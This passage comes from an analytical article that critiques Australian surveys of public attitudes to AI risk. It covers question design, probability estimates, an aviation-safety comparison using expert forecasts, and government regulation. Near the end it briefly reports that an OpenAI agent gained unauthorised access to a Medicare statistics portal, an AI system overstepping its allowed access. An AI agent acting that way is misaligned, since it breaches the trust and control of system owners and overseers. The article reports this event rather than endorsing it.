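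These topics were already common in polling on AI risk. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about a pause on some AI research, a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years, the most likely threats to human existence, and whether AI would do more good or harm. That poll was partly meant to repeat and extend an earlier one by YouGov. The overlap with SARA doesn't prove that the Australian team copied the questions.

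### Did the survey draw out more concern than people feel?

The team also posted its findings on an online forum for the effective altruism movement, where one reader was mildly worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt. The reader was surprised that the public seemed more concerned about large, abstract risks than about smaller, better defined ones such as bias, and that people who mostly supported AI wanted so much regulation. The reader also thought the answers looked surprisingly like the views of experts on existential risk.

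The resemblance is weak evidence on its own. The Center for AI Safety's statement appeared eight months before the fieldwork, so some Australians could have picked up these views from the news. But the questionnaire's makers and funder came from a movement that takes extreme risks from AI seriously, and questions that steered people towards the movement's views would have produced similar results.

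A member of the SARA team replied that the answers were not very surprising, because the public had also given high estimates in surveys for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The team member gave the public's estimate for AI as 5% and added that they, like most people, were not good at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. The reader was not fully convinced and answered that SARA's results seemed to imply a chance of extinction above 5%.

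The comparison with the tournament supports the objection more than the reply. The 5% was the median estimate that 912 college graduates gave for human extinction from any cause by 2100. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. The organisers then asked members of the same sample again, showing them examples of low probabilities and asking for odds instead of percentages. The median for extinction from any cause fell to about 1 in 15 million.

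An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, said in the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, because they are more used to reasoning about probability. The lower figure may not be the public's true opinion either, since examples of tiny probabilities may have lowered the answers. Most people probably had no settled number in mind and formed one partly in response to the question.

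The team member's admission that people are bad at judging small probabilities weakens the likelihood result considerably. SARA's 1 in 3 is evidence that many people find extinction from AI plausible enough to call it moderately likely, but not that they have weighed the chance and would give a similar answer if the question were asked in another format. The admission matters less for the results on priorities, because a person can sensibly want the government to prevent a disaster without knowing whether its probability is 0.1% or 10%.

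The team member offered what they called a weak hypothesis for why people support AI but also want it tightly controlled: people like technology, but when asked what the government should do, they want it to keep them safe. Australians also support both buying nuclear submarines and banning nuclear weapons, which the team member did not see as necessarily contradictory.

The team member also conceded that they did not know whether the answers would have changed if the survey had made the trade-offs more prominent, for example by telling people what they would lose if the government put risks first, and asked readers how to do this better. So the objection still applies to the questions about the regulator and the pause, where people could say yes without giving anything up. It is weaker for the question about the top three priorities, where choosing one action meant giving up another, though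 only another action on AI. The team took up the problem in its next survey, and Noetel reported that the 2025 wave asked people how long a delay they would accept in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

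## The 2025 survey: how much AI risk Australians would accept

The 2025 wave of SARA asked 933 Australians how safe AI should be and what they would give up to make it safer. The team compiled the survey's technical report on 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

Noetel presented the results in the January 2026 article without saying when people answered, how the team recruited them or whether it weighted their answers. The quotas and census adjustment used in 2024 may not have carried over. For a random sample of 933 people, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points on a result of 94%, 2.6 points on 80% and 3.2 points on an even split. As in 2024, these margins are best read as minimums.

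None of the questions behind the article's results matches the published wording of a 2024 question, so the results can't show whether Australians became more worried.

### As safe as flying

In the 2025 wave, 94% of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel takes "expected" to mean "demanded" rather than "predicted", which is the more natural reading. He puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, and the number of deaths at about 150 a year worldwide.

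Few respondents would have known those numbers. Most people think of flying as very safe, so the result is good evidence that respondents want AI to be very safe too, but weak evidence that they want any particular level of risk. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to ask for aviation's level of safety.

Other questions did involve trade-offs. Most people (80%) would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

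These answers are hard to reconcile with the 94%. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, a 1% chance of one gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the same as taking 30,000 commercial flights. Even the 0.5% risk that would remain after the ten-year delay equals the risk of 15,000 flights. If everyone who didn't refuse the 1% risk would accept it, at least 44% of respondents both wanted AI to be as safe as flying and would accept a risk thousands of times that of a single flight.

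A 1% risk would also fail aviation's safety standard. Regulators require a failure that could destroy an aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A 1% chance of catastrophe over 75 years is about 15 in a billion per hour, which would exceed that limit even if the catastrophe killed no more people than a plane crash. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) traces the aviation figure to expert consensus and notes that no major jurisdiction has yet decided on an acceptable failure rate for AI. The paper calls for public deliberation to set one.

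People can give both answers without contradicting themselves. A patient may want the hospital lift to be as safe as a plane and still accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation that would cure her cancer. The aviation question mentioned no benefit, while the question about the 1% risk included two enormous ones. How strict Australians are about AI therefore depends heavily on whether the question mentions benefits.

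A surprising number of people turned the offer down. For a 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years, a 1% chance of extinction shortens life by 0.4 years on average, or about five months, while the deal adds 20 years. Anyone who cared only about their own lifespan should accept. Those who refused may have been thinking of their children or of everyone else who would die. They may also have doubted that the benefits would arrive, or thought it wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

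The support for delay is easier to explain, because the question specified how long the wait would be but apparently not what people would miss during it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could add 20 years to people's lives, a ten-year delay would mean that roughly 600 million people died before they could benefit. Respondents also didn't have to consider whether a delay was possible. Stopping AI development in Australia alone would barely reduce the global risk, so the delay that the 80% supported would need the agreement of the United States and China.

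### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel claims that experts consider AI at least 4,000 times as risky as commercial flight, and that AI experts put the figure at 30,000 times. His article doesn't show the calculation. This reconstruction uses figures from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

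If $p_c$ is the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, including extinction, and $p_e$ is the chance of extinction, the reconstructed ratio is

$$\frac{8\text{ billion} \times p_e + 0.8\text{ billion} \times (p_c - p_e)}{75 \times 150}$$

The top line gives the expected deaths, meaning the number of people who would die in each outcome times its probability. Extinction counts as 8 billion deaths and any smaller catastrophe as a tenth of that. The bottom line gives the number of people who would die in plane crashes over 75 years at 150 deaths a year.

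| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a smaller catastrophe | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30.4 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths from a smaller catastrophe | 14 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 592,000 | 4.16 million |
| Ratio to aviation | About 3,950 | About 27,700 |

These round to Noetel's 4,000 and 30,000. His image of five Dreamliners crashing every day also fits, because 592,000 deaths a year is about 1,620 a day, or 324 per plane, which is close to the capacity of the largest model. So he probably used this method or a very similar one.

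Extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths and three-quarters of the AI experts', even though both groups thought it much less likely than a smaller catastrophe. If every catastrophe, including extinction, were counted as killing only a tenth of humanity, the ratios would fall to about 1,500 and 8,500. But a tenth is the minimum for a catastrophe. If the smaller catastrophes killed half of humanity, the ratios would rise to about 8,900 and 53,000.

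The assumption that deaths are spread evenly over 75 years also affects the comparison, because Noetel describes the result as the risk that Australians "currently face". The superforecasters placed nearly all of the risk after 2030, with only a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe and a 0.0001% chance of extinction by then. The same calculation for the eight years from 2022 to 2030 gives a ratio of about 70 using the superforecasters' estimates and 3,500 using the AI experts' estimates.

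The comparison also averages aviation deaths over everyone alive, including people who never fly. Someone who takes ten flights a year has about a 1 in 3 million chance of dying that way each year. For that person, AI is about 220 times as dangerous as flying, based on the superforecasters' figure.

A more basic difference is that deaths in plane crashes are counted, while the number of deaths from AI is a guess about events that have never happened. Noetel says the forecasts of 2% to 12% come from people with proven records in prediction tournaments. If these figures come from the tournament, his description fits the 88 superforecasters behind the 2%, though they earned their records on questions about the next few years. The 12% is the median forecast of 30 AI experts, whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of the subject. People who volunteer for a tournament about threats to humanity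 may also be more worried than AI experts in general.

However, the claim that AI is far less safe than aviation depends much less on exact forecasts than the figure of 4,000 does. To match aviation, the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 71,000. Even a sceptic who puts it at 1 in 10,000 would be rating AI as about 7 times as risky as flying by this measure. But a standard this strict would rule out almost any technology with a small chance of causing a global disaster, and SARA didn't ask people whether they wanted that.

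### What newer forecasts say

The tournament took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe on the same scale. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

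| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The range for 2100 has barely changed. If every catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the 2026 forecasts give ratios of about 1,400 and 7,100, compared with 1,500 and 8,500 in 2022. The 2022 figures came from two groups that disagreed, while the 2026 figures come from the same experts considering two scenarios. The forecasts for the next few years differ much more from those made in 2022. If progress is rapid, the experts' chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 100 times what the superforecasters gave in 2022, which makes Noetel's use of "currently" easier to defend.

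The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, but the median member of the public gave it 35%. People can therefore demand that AI be very safe while thinking a disaster less likely than experts do.

Noetel's group and MIT defined "catastrophic" more loosely in their study of 272 experts, as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a chance above 10% of reaching that level by 2030. Using these figures in the aviation calculation would greatly exaggerate the ratio, because a disaster could count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

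### Trust, and whether AI needs its own rules

Only 23% of people in the 2025 wave trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026) reported that just 4% of the 1,511 respondents to a survey by Australia's privacy regulator felt they could trust AI companies. That figure may be lower because respondents were thinking about their personal data, and people may trust a company more to prevent accidents than to leave their data alone.

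SARA also found strong support for regulation. Some 83% said that regulation lags behind the technology, and 72% wanted the government to put managing risks before driving innovation. Asked to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Those shares add up to 100%, so people who expected the government to get it about right had to pick a side. Leaving out a middle option can affect the result. In the Safe AI Campaign poll of January 2026, for example, 69% chose strict rules once the pollsters removed a "balanced" answer, according to Calabrese. People in the middle could account for SARA's whole 74-to-26 lead only if nearly all of them leaned the same way, but the lead probably overstates how many people feel strongly.

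Melbourne Business School found that 90% of Australians were unaware of any Australian law, regulation or policy on AI, and that only 30% thought current safeguards were adequate. The answers to SARA are therefore better evidence of how much people trust the government to act than of where the law falls short.

That distinction matters for the main argument against new rules. The Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the Australian government on economic policy, holds that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort". According to Noetel, the Commission argues that badly designed rules could slow innovation and waste productivity gains, so the government should rely first on privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law. Such laws can apply whatever the technology, so a bank can break the law by discriminating against women whether it uses AI or a spreadsheet. The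 Commission also wanted the government to pause its work on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI until it had checked which risks existing regulators could not handle, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025).

Noetel replies that distrust holds back the use of AI more than regulation does. In SARA, 9 in 10 people said that measures such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would increase their trust. In a Tech Policy Design Institute survey of over 2,300 people, reported by CFOtech Australia in May 2026, 70% said they would use AI more under strong rules. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, has also argued that making AI safe will increase its use. But people don't always do what they tell pollsters they would. The Commission could also be right about innovation even if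 the public is keen on rules, because companies might build less or launch their products elsewhere.

Noetel also replies that consumer law doesn't cover the risks of autonomous systems that pursue goals. A poll can't settle whether he is right, but expert studies can help. The article in The Strategist describes one in which 64 experts assessed five national-scale threats from AI, using a method from Britain's national risk assessment. It found that existing regulators had most AI risks under control but that protection against threats to national security was inadequate. This supports the Commission's view of everyday harms and Noetel's view of the most serious ones.

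In the Tech Policy Design Institute's survey, 49% of respondents wanted rules for particular sectors, either alone or together with a general AI law. People who support regulation therefore do not always want a single new law, and part of the public may be closer to the Commission's view than SARA's forced choices suggest.

### What the government did next

In November 2025 the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI and advise on its risks. Noetel welcomed the announcement. According to the Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), only 9% of Australians had heard of the institute or of the national AI plan. In a survey of experts that Cyber Daily reported, 58.2% wanted the institute to work on both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias, 30.6% on catastrophic risks alone and 11.2% on broader harms alone.

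An institute that tests and advises is compatible with the Commission's approach, but the government has since gone further. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 10 November the government announced a safety regulator and legally binding standards for every company that wants to offer the most advanced AI in Australia (The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The companies would have to report incidents quickly and submit their models to independent evaluation. The government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027 (Mills, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, 2026).

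Two of those requirements, incident reporting and independent checks, are among the safeguards that SARA's respondents said would increase their trust. The government presented its plan as a response to the Medicare breach, so this overlap doesn't show that the survey persuaded it.

### The Lowy Institute's trend

Unlike SARA, a poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, shows how opinion has changed. The share of respondents who said that the potential risks of AI to society outweigh the potential benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in March 2026, while the share who said the opposite fell from 45% to 34% (Lowy Institute, *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Charles Lyons-Jones, who oversees the poll, wrote that the pattern holds across age, education and income.

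Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported on 16 November that a later Lowy survey put the figure at 65%. The one-point rise could easily be chance, so most of the change came before March 2026, and thus before the Medicare breach.

The Safe AI Campaign's figure of 46% is lower than Lowy's March result partly because 21% of its respondents said they were unsure. Leaving them out raises the figure to 58%, which removes two-thirds of the gap.
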